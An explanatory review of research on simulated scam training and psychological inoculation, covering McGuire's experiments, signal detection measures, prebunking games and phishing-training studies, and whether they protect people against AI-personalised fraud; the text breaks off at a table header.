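# Simulated scam training and AI-personalised fraud: what inoculation protects against and where the analogy fails

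## Inoculation, simulated scams and how protection is measured

Simulated scam training gives people practice on harmless imitation scams, with feedback, so that they will recognise a real one later. Its advocates often compare it to vaccination, a comparison taken from psychological inoculation, which prepares people to resist persuasion by warning them of an attack and showing them a weakened, refuted version of it. Both methods were developed against messages written in advance and sent unchanged to everyone. Fraudsters can now use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write a separate message for each target and carry on the conversation, and it is an open question how far the training still protects people against this. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.877 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2025, about 85% of it from fraud. Most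 victims never complain to a federal agency, and Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, estimates that individuals lost about $68 billion to scams that year.

### McGuire's idea

The social psychologist William McGuire, in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. This leaves them confident but badly prepared, like someone raised in a germ-free environment who then meets a virus. The problem ought to be worst for what McGuire called cultural truisms, which nearly everyone believes and hardly anyone attacks, such as the idea that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Giving people more reasons to believe a truism does little, because they see no need for them, so exposing them to a small dose of opposing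 argument should protect the belief better.

The inoculation treatment has two working parts, perceived threat and refutation in advance. To perceive a threat, the person has to notice that the belief is open to attack, either because someone says so or because an unexpected counterargument turns up. In the refutation, the person meets a weak form of the counterargument together with the reasons why it fails. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) describes both parts and reports a repeat of the first inoculation experiment, with 679 participants, that largely confirmed the original result.

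One belief McGuire tested was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The inoculating text said that this was obviously true but that one occasionally hears misguided attacks on it. It mentioned two, including the claim that yearly visits would overwhelm medical facilities, and refuted each in detail. Participants later read a full-strength essay against check-ups, supported by what looked like facts.

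In a scam version, the threat might be a bank's warning that someone may phone the customer, claim that thieves have got into the account, and urge the customer to move their savings to a "safe account". The bank then plays a short, clumsy recording of such a call and explains that no bank protects money by asking its owner to transfer it. When the real call comes, with more pressure and the correct name of the local branch, the customer already has an answer.

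Threat may be the harder part to produce with fraud, because people tend to think of victims as somebody else. A woman in her fifties who lost money to a false job offer told Gallup that she had always thought it was older people who got scammed. In a study of 57 pupils and staff at one school, *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School Environment* (2020), participants overrated their ability to detect deception, whatever their technical background. (Phishing is the use of messages that imitate a trusted sender to obtain a click, a password or a payment; spear phishing aims such a message at a particular person.) The participants' overconfidence looks much like the untested confidence McGuire had in mind.

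Some related terms are easily confused with inoculation. Forewarning tells people that an attempt to influence or deceive them is coming, and need not include a refutation. Prebunking is inoculation applied to misinformation or manipulation before people encounter it. Cross-protection is resistance to attacks that the inoculation did not mention. McGuire already tested for it by attacking some beliefs with the arguments he had refuted and others with new ones. Cross-protection is the part of the theory that matters most here, because a fraudster who writes a new story for each target will seldom use the one from the lesson.

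### Forms of simulated scam training

In a training game, the player works through invented attacks, sometimes from the attacker's side. The review *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists What.Hack, a role-playing phishing simulation from 2019. The best-known similar games are Bad News and Go Viral!, two prebunking games that have the player act as someone who spreads misinformation.

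In message-sorting lessons, which have no story, the trainee labels a series of genuine and fraudulent messages and learns immediately whether each label was right. Psychologists call this inductive learning because the trainee learns the difference from many examples instead of from a rule. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, tested the same procedure on true and fake news with 282 online participants, with and without a game built around it.

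In a staged conversation, a trainer or chatbot plays the fraudster by telephone or in a chat window and presses the trainee for a code or a transfer. Afterwards, the two review the moments at which the trainee could have stopped. Unlike a single email, the exercise makes the trainee practise refusing more than once, to someone who answers back.

In embedded training, an employer sends its staff a simulated phishing email without notice, and anyone who clicks the link sees a short lesson. The training is designed to teach only people who click, and they get the lesson seconds after their mistake, during their usual work. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) credits the method to its own CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory.

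### What language models change

A fraudster who wanted to target one person used to spend hours reading about them, composing a plausible message and answering replies. A language model does this for a few cents, so AI-personalised fraud, in which a model tailors the message or conversation to facts about the target, makes sense even against people with little to steal. The model also replies in real time and writes fluently, without the spelling mistakes that older advice told people to look for. The FBI describes investment fraudsters who use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to the person on the other end. Good replies can overcome a target's suspicion. One victim, deceived by a caller posing as a veterinary clinic, told Gallup that "their answers were slowly getting rid of any doubt I had". Nothing in her account points to AI, but a model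 can do this to many people at once instead of one at a time, as a human caller must. It is hard to say how often this already happens. Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 4% of the losses in the FBI's figures, or $893 million, and respondents told Gallup that AI or a deepfake (synthetic video or audio of a person) played a part in 12% of scams. Both figures depend on what victims noticed, so they leave out cases where the victim didn't recognise the AI.

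### Hits, false alarms and the two ways to improve

If people flag more of the scams in a mixture of scams and genuine messages after a lesson than before it, the lesson has not necessarily worked. Someone who flagged every message would also catch every scam, but without distinguishing scams from genuine messages.

So a study needs both a hit rate, the share of scams that a person calls scams, and a false-alarm rate, the share of genuine messages that the same person calls scams. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a typical test, in which people rate each of 40 emails on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Either of the two suspicious ratings counts as a hit if the email is phishing and as a false alarm if it is safe.

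Signal detection theory uses these two rates to measure two separate qualities of a person. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, gives the example of a radar operator who must decide whether a blip is an aircraft or static. How well the operator tells the two apart is independent of how readily they raise the alarm. In the theory, each message seems suspicious to some degree. The suspiciousness of genuine messages follows a bell curve, and that of scams follows another with the same spread but a higher average. The person calls every message above some threshold a scam, but because the curves overlap, no threshold separates scams from genuine messages perfectly.

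Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between them. Neither is visible directly, but both follow from the two rates. Let z(p) be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a proportion p under the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Put the average for genuine messages at 0, the average for scams at d', and the threshold at k. The false-alarm rate is then the part of the genuine curve above k, which gives z(false alarms) = −k. The hit rate is the part of the scam curve above k, which gives z(hits) = d' − k. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves

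d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

and since c is k − d'/2,

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]/2.

A positive c belongs to a trusting person, who lets doubtful messages through. A negative c belongs to a suspicious one.

Suppose a trainee catches 60% of scams before a lesson and 75% after it, but their false alarm rate also rises, from 20% to 34%. If the trainer reports only the increase in scams caught, the lesson looks like a success.

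| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After the lesson | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | −0.13 |
| After a lesson that left false alarms alone | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |

Discrimination (d') has stayed near 1.10, and the threshold has moved. The trainee has become more suspicious but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. If false alarms had stayed at 20%, the same increase in hits would have raised d' to about 1.52, a real gain in skill.

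Studies of misinformation training games had reported that players went on to call more fake stories fake, which could reflect either better discrimination or greater suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed such studies with receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold that a rating scale allows. Better discrimination raises the curve, while greater suspicion only moves a person along it. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players of Bad News and Go Viral! had moved along the curve, answering "false" more often to true and fake items alike. Other researchers dispute this, and the review *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* treats the matter as unsettled.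 Either way, a study of scam training that included no genuine messages cannot show whether participants became better at recognising scams or just more suspicious of every message.

Suspicion may still be useful. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) applied these measures to phishing in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*. Carnegie Mellon University reported Canfield's view that embedded training probably makes people more cautious without always making them better judges, and that caution may be more useful than better judgement. In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) later compared costs and benefits and found a greater net benefit in changing response bias than in raising discrimination.

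Whether that holds in a given case depends on how rare scams are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the invented trainee sees 1,000 messages, of which 10 are scams, they catch 6 scams and wrongly flag 198 genuine messages before the lesson. After it, they catch 7.5 scams on average and wrongly flag about 337 genuine messages. That is about 92 more false alarms for each additional scam caught. Many people would accept this if a false alarm meant a minute spent checking, but they might well refuse if it meant ignoring a message from the hospital or the tax office.

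### Four outcomes that studies confuse

d' measures only how well people sort test messages, and studies of scam training also report several other measures of effectiveness. Knowledge is the easiest to measure. A quiz can test whether someone knows that a bank will never ask for a password, and a lesson can raise the score within minutes. But knowledge is a weak guide to what people do. The victims Gallup interviewed included a cybersecurity student and an accountant whose office phones to confirm payment details before wiring money. Both lost money through social media, one to a fake seller and the other to a fake advertisement.

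Judgement of test messages, which d' and c usually measure, comes closer, but test conditions make the task easier than it is in daily life. In the 40-email test above, the instructions announce that some of the emails are phishing, and each email stays on the screen for up to two minutes. A woman told Gallup that her father was issuing the payroll when an email arrived, apparently from an employee, asking him to change the bank details for that day's payment. He was busy and did it immediately, though he might have done well on the test.

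Stated intention is what people say they would do with a message, and it can differ from their judgement of the message in either direction. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, measured the two separately, asking participants both whether an email was malicious and whether they would keep it, trash it or seek further information. Someone who misjudges an email but decides to look into it first may come to no harm. Canfield and colleagues likewise found that people perform differently when they evaluate messages and when they decide how to respond to them, so a study that measures only one of these does not establish the other.

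Fraud-prevention programmes aim to change how people behave when money or credentials are at stake, but few studies can observe that behaviour. One approach is to look for it in records of ordinary computer use. *Challenges in Using Data Logs to Validate Phishing Detection Ability Metrics* (2017) compared people's scores on a detection task with logs from a long-running study of their own computers. Another approach is to send imitation scams to people who do not expect them and count who responds. This captures real behaviour, but usually only the first step. Someone who clicks a link may still back out before typing a password into a false page or making a payment. In nearly half of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim personally sent the money, and half of all the scams used two or more channels, such as a telephone call followed by text messages. Someone who ignores a scam email may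 therefore still be persuaded by a telephone call.

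## What persuasion experiments show about inoculation

The experiments that gave inoculation its name measured how firmly students held on to beliefs about health after reading an essay attacking those beliefs. They did not involve scams or measure clicks or payments, so they are only indirect evidence about fraud. They are still among the clearest evidence on whether preparing people for one attack also protects them against a different one.

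### Defending a truism

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis ran the first of these experiments in 1961. They chose health truisms because a student who had already argued about a topic would arrive partly inoculated. Vinson (1978) reports in *Resistance to Persuasion* that at least three-quarters of the students tested marked 15 on a 15-point scale of agreement with statements such as "Mental illness is not contagious". Scores that high also meant that an attack could lower agreement a great deal, so a defence could prevent a large drop.

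The students worked through defences of several truisms in one session and read attacks on them two days later. Some truisms received a supportive defence, which gave reasons for the belief. Others received a refutational defence, McGuire's inoculation treatment, which refuted arguments that the attack later presented at full strength. Without any defence, one short attacking essay lowered average belief from 12.62, near certainty, to 6.64, on the border between "uncertain" and "probably false". Average belief after the attack was 7.39 with a supportive defence, only slightly higher than with no defence, and about 10.2 with a refutational defence.

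The supportive defence looked like the better one until the attack came. Students who read it and faced no attack averaged 14.34, the highest score of any group. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. It suggests that judging a lesson by how confident people feel at the end can mislead.

The 1961 paper gave too little statistical detail to calculate the size of the effect, which is one reason Fransen and colleagues repeated the experiment. They attacked the students' beliefs two to seven days after the treatment. Belief fell by 2.22 points among untreated students, 2.40 after a supportive defence and 1.40 after inoculation, so inoculation prevented a little over a third of the decline. Most of this protection came from one of the two topics, the importance of investing in education. On the benefits of antibiotics, for which the team reused McGuire's sixty-year-old essays, inoculated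 students did not hold their belief significantly better than untreated ones. In a pilot test with 56 students, none of McGuire's original truisms still averaged the 13 points that had once qualified a belief as a truism.

### Attacks that the lesson left out

The companion experiment by Papageorgis and McGuire (1961) is more relevant to fraud. It tested for "a generalized immunization effect", or cross-protection, according to its abstract, which is reprinted in the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021). The attack came a week after the defence. Vinson attributes what appear to be this experiment's figures to McGuire alone. Belief was 13.23 without an attack and 5.73 after an attack with no defence. Among students who had read refutations of arguments that the attack did not use, it was 8.70, not significantly lower than among students who had read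 refutations of the attack's own arguments.

In a later experiment, however, McGuire found that refutation protected students very well against the refuted arguments but not at all against new ones. The 168 students completed the experiment in a single two-hour session, which the experimenters presented as a test of analytic ability for selecting government personnel.

Because some of the attacks were much stronger than others, the raw scores are hard to compare. It helps to ask what share of the damage each defence prevented. If *C* is average belief with no attack, *A* is belief after an attack with no defence, and *D* is belief after a defence and then an attack, that share is

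(*D* − *A*) / (*C* − *A*).

The table applies this to the published averages, and includes a further experiment by McGuire with a two-day gap.

| Time between defence and attack | Defence | Damage prevented, refuted arguments | Damage prevented, new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Refutation only | 89% | 1% |
| Same session | Refutation and supporting reasons | 63% | 52% |
| Two days (McGuire and Papageorgis) | Refutation only | about 60% | not tested |
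| Two days (McGuire's further experiment) | Refutation only | 60% | 30% |
| One week | Refutation only | not significantly different from new arguments | 40% |

McGuire explained the pattern by arguing that people need time to build a defence. Reading a refutation makes them look for reasons to hold the belief, but they have had no practice and cannot find any in a few minutes. If the experimenter supplies the reasons, as in the table's second row, they do not need this time. McGuire therefore expected cross-protection to grow for a while after the lesson and then fade as the motivation wore off.

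This account rests on only a handful of experiments, which used different students and essays. In the further two-day experiment, the attack was so weak that neither kind of refutation did better than no defence by a statistically significant margin. The evidence for the finding about supporting reasons is stronger, because McGuire compared the two treatments within one experiment.

Cross-protection may have arisen because the lesson taught students to see through bad arguments, or because it made them distrust any argument against the belief. In the one-week experiment, students also rated the credibility of the attacking essay. Untreated students gave it about 54 points out of 70, while inoculated students gave it scores in the mid-forties, whether or not their lesson had covered its arguments. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because students never read a sound argument,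 so McGuire could not measure false alarms, in which students wrongly reject one. General distrust could protect a mistaken belief. One of the truisms students learned to defend was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, advice that doctors have since dropped.

A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains (2010) pooled results from the decades of inoculation research that followed. Fransen and colleagues report its average effect as about *f* = 0.21 compared with no treatment and *f* = 0.11 compared with a supportive defence. With two groups, *f* is half the difference between their averages in standard deviations, so the differences are roughly 0.4 and 0.2. The average inoculated person resisted the attack better than about two-thirds of untreated people. The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's experiments, because their statistics were insufficient, and only about half of its studies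 compared inoculation with a supportive defence.

Banas and Rains did not find the early growth in protection that McGuire had predicted. Protection was about as strong immediately as after a moderate delay, and weakened after roughly two weeks. They did find cross-protection, in line with the more hopeful early results. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) cites this finding as "umbrella protection". But a "new" argument in this literature is still an argument against the same belief. A student whom McGuire had prepared to defend yearly check-ups met another objection to yearly check-ups. Someone who has learned about fake bank calls would have to generalise much further to recognise a fake vet.

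### From defending beliefs to spotting techniques

Nobody can write a refutation for every false story in advance, so around 2019 researchers led by Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden began to inoculate people against the methods of misinformation instead of its content. They hoped the methods would change more slowly than the stories. Fraud trainers can't anticipate every scam either, and they have largely adopted the same approach.

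In the browser game Bad News, the player tries to gain followers on an imitation of Twitter by spreading falsehoods, and earns badges for six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. More than a million people have played it, according to *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025). In the game's first evaluation, some 14,000 players rated the reliability of invented and real headlines before and after playing, and they rated the invented ones as less reliable afterwards.

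Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short inoculation videos about techniques such as emotional language, false dichotomies and scapegoating. They then ran videos from the set as YouTube advertisements, which Komissarov says reached about 5.4 million users at roughly five cents a view. Viewers became about 5% better on average at identifying the techniques, a respectable result for a 90-second advertisement. But the test measured whether viewers could identify a manipulation technique, which a person can do without knowing whether the message is true, let alone acting on that knowledge.

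Fransen and colleagues doubt that technique training is inoculation in McGuire's sense. McGuire's treatment strengthens a particular belief by getting people to think about it and find reasons for it. Technique training teaches people to notice something about the message and leaves the belief as it was. If they are right, sixty years of inoculation research is not enough to show that technique training works, and it needs to be tested separately.

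### Better judgement or more suspicion

The evidence from inoculation games has been disputed since Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the studies. They found that the games generally made players more suspicious of news but no better at telling true from false. Players did improve at this in two of the datasets, and part of the dispute has been about why.

The original evaluation of the game, with 14,000 players, used false headlines that the researchers had invented and true ones that had been widely reported. Players rated the true headlines close to the top of the scale even before the game. A player who only became warier could therefore rate the unfamiliar headlines lower, rate the familiar ones the same as before, and appear to have become better at telling true from false.

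The other dataset came from India, where 1,002 adults showed a sizeable gain of 0.45 standard deviations. They had all judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues tested this with 150 Indian participants, using the same headlines and a plan filed before data collection. Half the participants saw the sets in reverse order, and the gain disappeared. Discrimination changed by 0.04 standard deviations, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about ten times as likely under no effect as under some effect. Suspicion did not rise significantly either, so the game seems to have had little effect on either measure in this study.

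The theory's proponents had answered two months earlier. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general.

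The two results conflict less than they seem to. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and each participant judged only two true headlines per test. Their study can rule out the large gain from India but not a small one, which a pool of 37,025 people is well suited to detect. Neither team is neutral. Seabrooke's co-authors wrote the original critique, and van der Linden, who helped to create Bad News, co-wrote the meta-analysis. Stafford notes that its 33 experiments come from inoculation's proponents.

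Other studies suggest that the effects are small and inconsistent. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, a study of 353 Canadian undergraduates, found that players became more suspicious, with little if any change in their ability to tell true from false. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation focused on accuracy improved people's recognition of false statements against climate action by about 0.11 standard deviations, but did not improve their judgement of true statements or of false statements in favour of action.

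Seabrooke and colleagues' table of earlier work includes an experiment relevant to scam training, in which 2,558 participants either only played the game Bad News or played it and then did exercises with feedback on their answers. After the game alone, participants were no better at telling genuine items from false ones, and their suspicion rose by 0.35 standard deviations. With feedback, suspicion rose by only 0.16 standard deviations, and their ability to tell the items apart improved slightly, by 0.06. Feedback on both genuine and false items may keep training from simply making people more distrustful.

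Researchers have also seldom measured the outcome in dispute, which is how well people tell misinformation from real information. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* is a meta-analysis of 42 studies, of which only 12 reported this outcome, while 31 reported how credible people found misinformation.

### Recognising manipulation is not judging truth

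People who learn to recognise a manipulation technique may still misjudge whether a message is true. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants that tested an inoculation against emotional manipulation. Participants got better at identifying the manipulation, but they got better at telling true from false only when the researchers added an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether the content was true.

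This is probably because honest people use the same techniques. A charity appeals to emotion, a tax office appeals to authority, and a bank's real fraud alert tells the customer to act quickly. Someone who has learned only to spot pressure will find it in all of these.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, used a language model and hand coding to sort the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. In a preregistered experiment with 749 US adults, some participants read about the strategies, practised identifying them on three claims with feedback, and were told that a persuasive technique does not by itself make a claim false. Everyone rated 20 claims, of which 13 were false and written by AI.

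The full briefing brought no statistically significant gain over no briefing on the main measure, the gap between ratings of true and false claims. It brought a barely significant gain on a secondary measure, the chance that a participant rated a true claim above a false one, which rose from 76% to 80%. If the normal distributions assumed in signal detection theory apply, sensitivity (d') rose from about 1.0 to 1.2. A person who wrongly flags one true claim in five would then catch about 64% of false ones instead of 56%. That gain would be useful if it is real. Belief in true claims was practically the same in every group, so the gain did not come from general suspicion.

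The benefit was concentrated in claims on topics participants found unfamiliar, where the rating gap grew by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.04 for familiar topics. This is encouraging for fraud prevention, because victims often have no independent knowledge of the supposed parcel, fine or investment. But few participants seem to have used the lesson knowingly. When explaining their ratings of false claims, people given the full briefing named one of its strategies in 4.1% of explanations, compared with 1.3% for people given no briefing. An accuracy prompt on its own made no detectable difference here, although many researchers regard it as a cheap and dependable aid.

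### How long protection lasts

In the meta-analysis of 42 studies, 35 tested people immediately after the training. The typical published effect therefore shows how people respond within minutes of being trained, but a fraudster may not ring for months.

The best evidence on longer periods comes from Maertens and colleagues (2025). Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises their five preregistered experiments, which used texts, videos and a game with 11,759 participants and tested people again after a delay. Texts and videos could still have an effect a month later, while the game's effect faded sooner. This fits poorly with the popular idea that active play has a more lasting effect than reading. How well people remembered the lesson largely explained how well it still protected them, and a booster session that refreshed their memory prolonged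 the protection.

McGuire had put more weight on motivation, which he thought came from the unease of discovering that a belief is open to attack. If protection depends mostly on memory, a booster doesn't need to frighten anyone again. It could be a short reminder of the lesson, cheap enough for a bank to send every few weeks. It would also have to reach people who remember being trained and see no need for more.

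### What carries over to fraud

The safest prediction is that a customer who has heard a refutation of the "safe account" story should be harder to fool with that same story, at least for some weeks. McGuire's experiments suggest that a list of debunked scams would protect poorly against a different story unless it came with the equivalent of supporting reasons. In fraud, these might be facts about how a real bank behaves, such as what its staff can do without the customer's help and what they will never ask for. Such facts stay true whatever the fraudster says. This is an extrapolation, though, because McGuire tested beliefs about toothbrushing and penicillin.

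Lessons about persuasion techniques should make people better at identifying pressure and false authority. The evidence so far suggests that they will improve people's ability to tell honest messages from dishonest ones only slightly, and that the gain will depend on whether the lesson includes honest messages that use the same techniques. The lessons may also make people more suspicious. Misinformation researchers have good reason to count that as a failure, because people who disbelieve true news are worse informed, but in fraud it may do little harm if suspicious people check whether a message is genuine.

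None of this work predicts how many people would refuse to pay a scammer. Participants rated beliefs, headlines and claims, with no money at risk and nobody waiting for an answer. The attacks in McGuire's 1961 experiment were authoritative-sounding texts, and McGuire thought it risky to generalise from them to attacks by friends or by "a physically present authority figure". A caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud department is not physically present, but is much closer to that figure than to an essay. Unlike the texts the students read, the caller can also reply to objections.

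## Experiments that train people on simulated scams and then test their judgement

Several research teams have tested training on scams themselves rather than on essays and headlines. Typically, some participants practise on imitation scams while others read advice or do something unrelated, and everyone then judges a set of messages. Trained participants tend to catch more scams, but much of the improvement comes from greater suspicion of messages in general, including genuine ones. There are exceptions, which give some indication of how to design a lesson.

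### A few minutes of practice on emails

Clifford Robb and Stephen Wendel trained people to recognise impostors claiming to represent a familiar organisation, in particular the Social Security Administration, which runs the US state pension. Their paper, *Who Can You Trust?* (2023), draws on a nationally representative group of more than 1,000 US adults. The training took less than five minutes, according to *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. Trainees saw a mixture of genuine and fake emails, and could inspect the sender or click on links before deciding which was which. One genuine email contained the question "Need a replacement card?" One fake invited people to review their Social Security statement, but it came from socialsecurity.org instead of the agency's real address, ssa.gov. After each decision, the trainees learned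 whether they were right and got a tip for next time.

Three other groups only read something: advice on spotting impostors, the agency's existing warnings or, for the control group, a text about internet addiction. Robb and Wendel tested everyone days later, and only the people who had practised did better. *Research Tests ‘Inoculation’ Against Social Security Scams*, an article from AARP, the US organisation for older people, reports that the trained group did better on genuine messages as well as fraudulent ones, so the lesson seems to have improved their judgement and not just raised their suspicion.

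Both accounts describe the gains as statistically significant, which does not show how large they were. The subject also suited a short lesson because trainees could rely on one simple fact, which few scams allow. A trainee who remembers the address ssa.gov can use it to check any email that claims to come from the Social Security Administration, whatever the email's story.

Robb and Wendel worked with Marti DeLiema, who studies fraud against older people, on a follow-up, *What Does Trust Have to Do with It?* (2024). They were interested in people who stop trusting real messages from government agencies and companies after encountering an impostor. The new lesson covered websites as well as emails, and one of its imitation web pages was so realistic that Google flagged it. Trained participants were again better than a control group at telling real from fake, although the lesson seemed to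 work better for emails than for websites. Written tips also helped this time, though less than practice did. The first experiment had found no benefit from reading, so it may have exaggerated the advantage of practice.

In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) modelled their experiment on Robb and Wendel's but got a less welcome result. The participants were 106 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (average age 20) and 108 older adults (average age 70). Everyone judged 24 emails, half of them scams, then did a short activity and immediately judged 24 new emails.

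In the interactive group, people read about four signs of a scam: a wrong sender address, misspellings, urgency, and a request to click a link or give sensitive information. They typed out the signs, then had to find two in each of three scam emails. The read-only group read the list but didn't do the exercise, and the control group did neither. Both of these groups looked at the same three emails and rated how personally relevant they were.

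| Group | Scams judged correctly, before | Scams judged correctly, after | Genuine emails judged correctly, before | Genuine emails judged correctly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | 70% | 81% | 59% | 46% |
| Read-only | 74% | 80% | 60% | 54% |
| Control | 70% | 67% | 65% | 63% |

The interactive group correctly identified 11 percentage points more scams after the exercise, but 13 points fewer genuine emails, and it called more than half of the genuine emails scams. Its overall accuracy fell from 64.5% to 63.5%. Alberts and colleagues found no reliable change in discrimination (d') in any group. Based on the averages in the table, the interactive group's d' was about 0.75 before the exercise and 0.78 after it. Its response bias (c) shifted from −0.16 to −0.52, towards calling emails scams. Older and younger adults did not differ on either measure.

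The trainees also felt surer of themselves. Before the lesson, higher confidence about a genuine email went with judging it correctly, but afterwards it went with getting it wrong. The trainees seem not to have noticed that their standards had shifted.

Alberts and colleagues nevertheless consider the added caution useful. They compare it to airport security, where missing a weapon is far worse than searching an innocent bag. But someone who doubts a genuine email from the pension office may delete it without the check that a suspicious bag would get.

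Practice improved judgement in Robb and Wendel's experiment but only raised suspicion in the UCLA one. The most likely reason is that Robb and Wendel's trainees also practised on genuine emails and learned each time whether they had mistaken one for a scam. The UCLA trainees practised only on three scams, which taught them that scams contain links and urgent requests but not that honest emails often do too. This explanation fits the trial of Bad News with added feedback, in which exercises on true and false items limited the rise in suspicion. But the two email experiments also differed in their participants, their test messages and the delay before the test, so settling the matter would take an experiment that varied only the presence of genuine emails. Such an experiment could also drop misspellings from the list of scam signs, since language models rarely make any.

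### A game about tactics

Lessons can also teach about fraud in general, without simulating an attack. Burke, Kieffer, Mottola and Perez-Arce tested lessons on financial fraud in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (2022) and found some benefit. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) doubt that such education is easy to sustain on a large scale or helps people recognise other kinds of scam. They also doubt that lessons about particular scams will stay useful, because the stories change too fast. They instead built a mobile game about scammers' tactics for India, with advice from Sander van der Linden, one of the researchers behind Bad News.

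Players of ShieldUp! go through increasingly difficult scams, choose what to do at each step, and then see an explanation of the scammer's method. The game covers six methods: fake popularity, false authority, a small request that grows into a large one, time pressure, strong emotion, and appeals to what a decent person ought to do. It ends with a short quiz.

Roy and colleagues randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to three groups. The first played ShieldUp! for about 15 minutes, the second watched existing awareness videos and read safety tips for about 10, and the third played Chrome's built-in dinosaur game for about 8. Everyone took a test before and after the activity, consisting of ten interactive mock-ups, five scams and five genuine. For each, they said whether it was a scam, how sure they were, and how likely they would be to continue.

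Players of ShieldUp! improved more at identifying scams than either of the other groups. Compared with the dinosaur game, ShieldUp! had a moderate effect, and the videos and tips had a smaller one. Both the players and the people who had watched the videos also became warier of some genuine offers, such as cashback rewards and shopping discounts. Three weeks later, according to Roy and colleagues, the players were still better at identifying scams, and the added distrust of genuine offers had gone.

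If that is right, the players became better judges, which would make it the best result in this literature. But there are two reasons to doubt it, both to do with how Roy and colleagues measured the gain.

Roy and colleagues wanted the tests before and after the game to be equally difficult, so they changed the appearance of each item and kept its plot. A participant who saw a job offer in the first test therefore saw much the same offer in the second. They also based both the game and the tests on the same collection of 31 victims' stories. This makes the tests realistic, but a good score is evidence of near transfer, the use of a skill on cases close to the training, and only weak evidence that a player would recognise a scam with an unfamiliar plot.

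The follow-up also seems to have had no untreated group, since the diagram of the experiment shows Roy and colleagues contacting only the game and video groups again after 21 days. Anyone who had worked out the ten stories in the meantime would catch more scams and accept more genuine offers, which would look like better judgement. Retesting the dinosaur players could have shown how much of the result came from familiarity with the test. Because the video group took the same tests as the game group, comparing the two can help show whether the game still had an advantage over videos after three weeks, but not whether either was still better than no training.

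The finding that training makes people distrust genuine offers has more support. Roy and colleagues note that Kubilay and four co-authors observed something similar in *Can You Spot a Scam?* (2023), which tried to measure and improve people's ability to identify scams. With the UCLA result, that makes three experiments in which a lesson made people warier of honest messages, at least at first. Only the Indian experiment reports that the effect wore off.

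### Advising a simulated victim

Language models have made it easier to practise on a simulated scammer who answers back. In *ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the trainee watches a chat between two simulated people, one of whom is trying to cheat the other. In the paper's example, a stranger writes to a grandmother from an unknown number, claims to be her grandson Mark, gains her trust, invents an emergency and asks for money. At six points, the trainee sends the grandmother private advice, which she takes into account if it is good. The trainee gets feedback at the end of each stage. The idea is that people learn a subject better when they have to explain it to someone else.

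Hoffman and colleagues tested four versions on 150 US adults. One group gave advice. A second group also had to answer multiple-choice questions about the scammer's tactics before giving advice. A third answered the questions while reading a fixed conversation and could not give advice. The control group read a chat between a mother and son about credit card skimming, which has little to do with impostors. Each group first watched a video on its topic.

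Participants took a two-part test immediately afterwards. For near transfer, they rated screenshots of twelve chats, six scams and six genuine, from −3 to +3, so the total for each set of six could range from −18 to +18. For far transfer, the use of a skill on clearly different cases, they read about eight broader situations, four scams and four genuine, and said how likely they would be to comply with the request. The maximum for each set of four was 28. The averages in the table are adjusted for differences between participants, such as their attitudes to security, and the totals are simple sums.

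| Group | Near: scams | Near: genuine | Near: total | Far: scams | Far: genuine | Far: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
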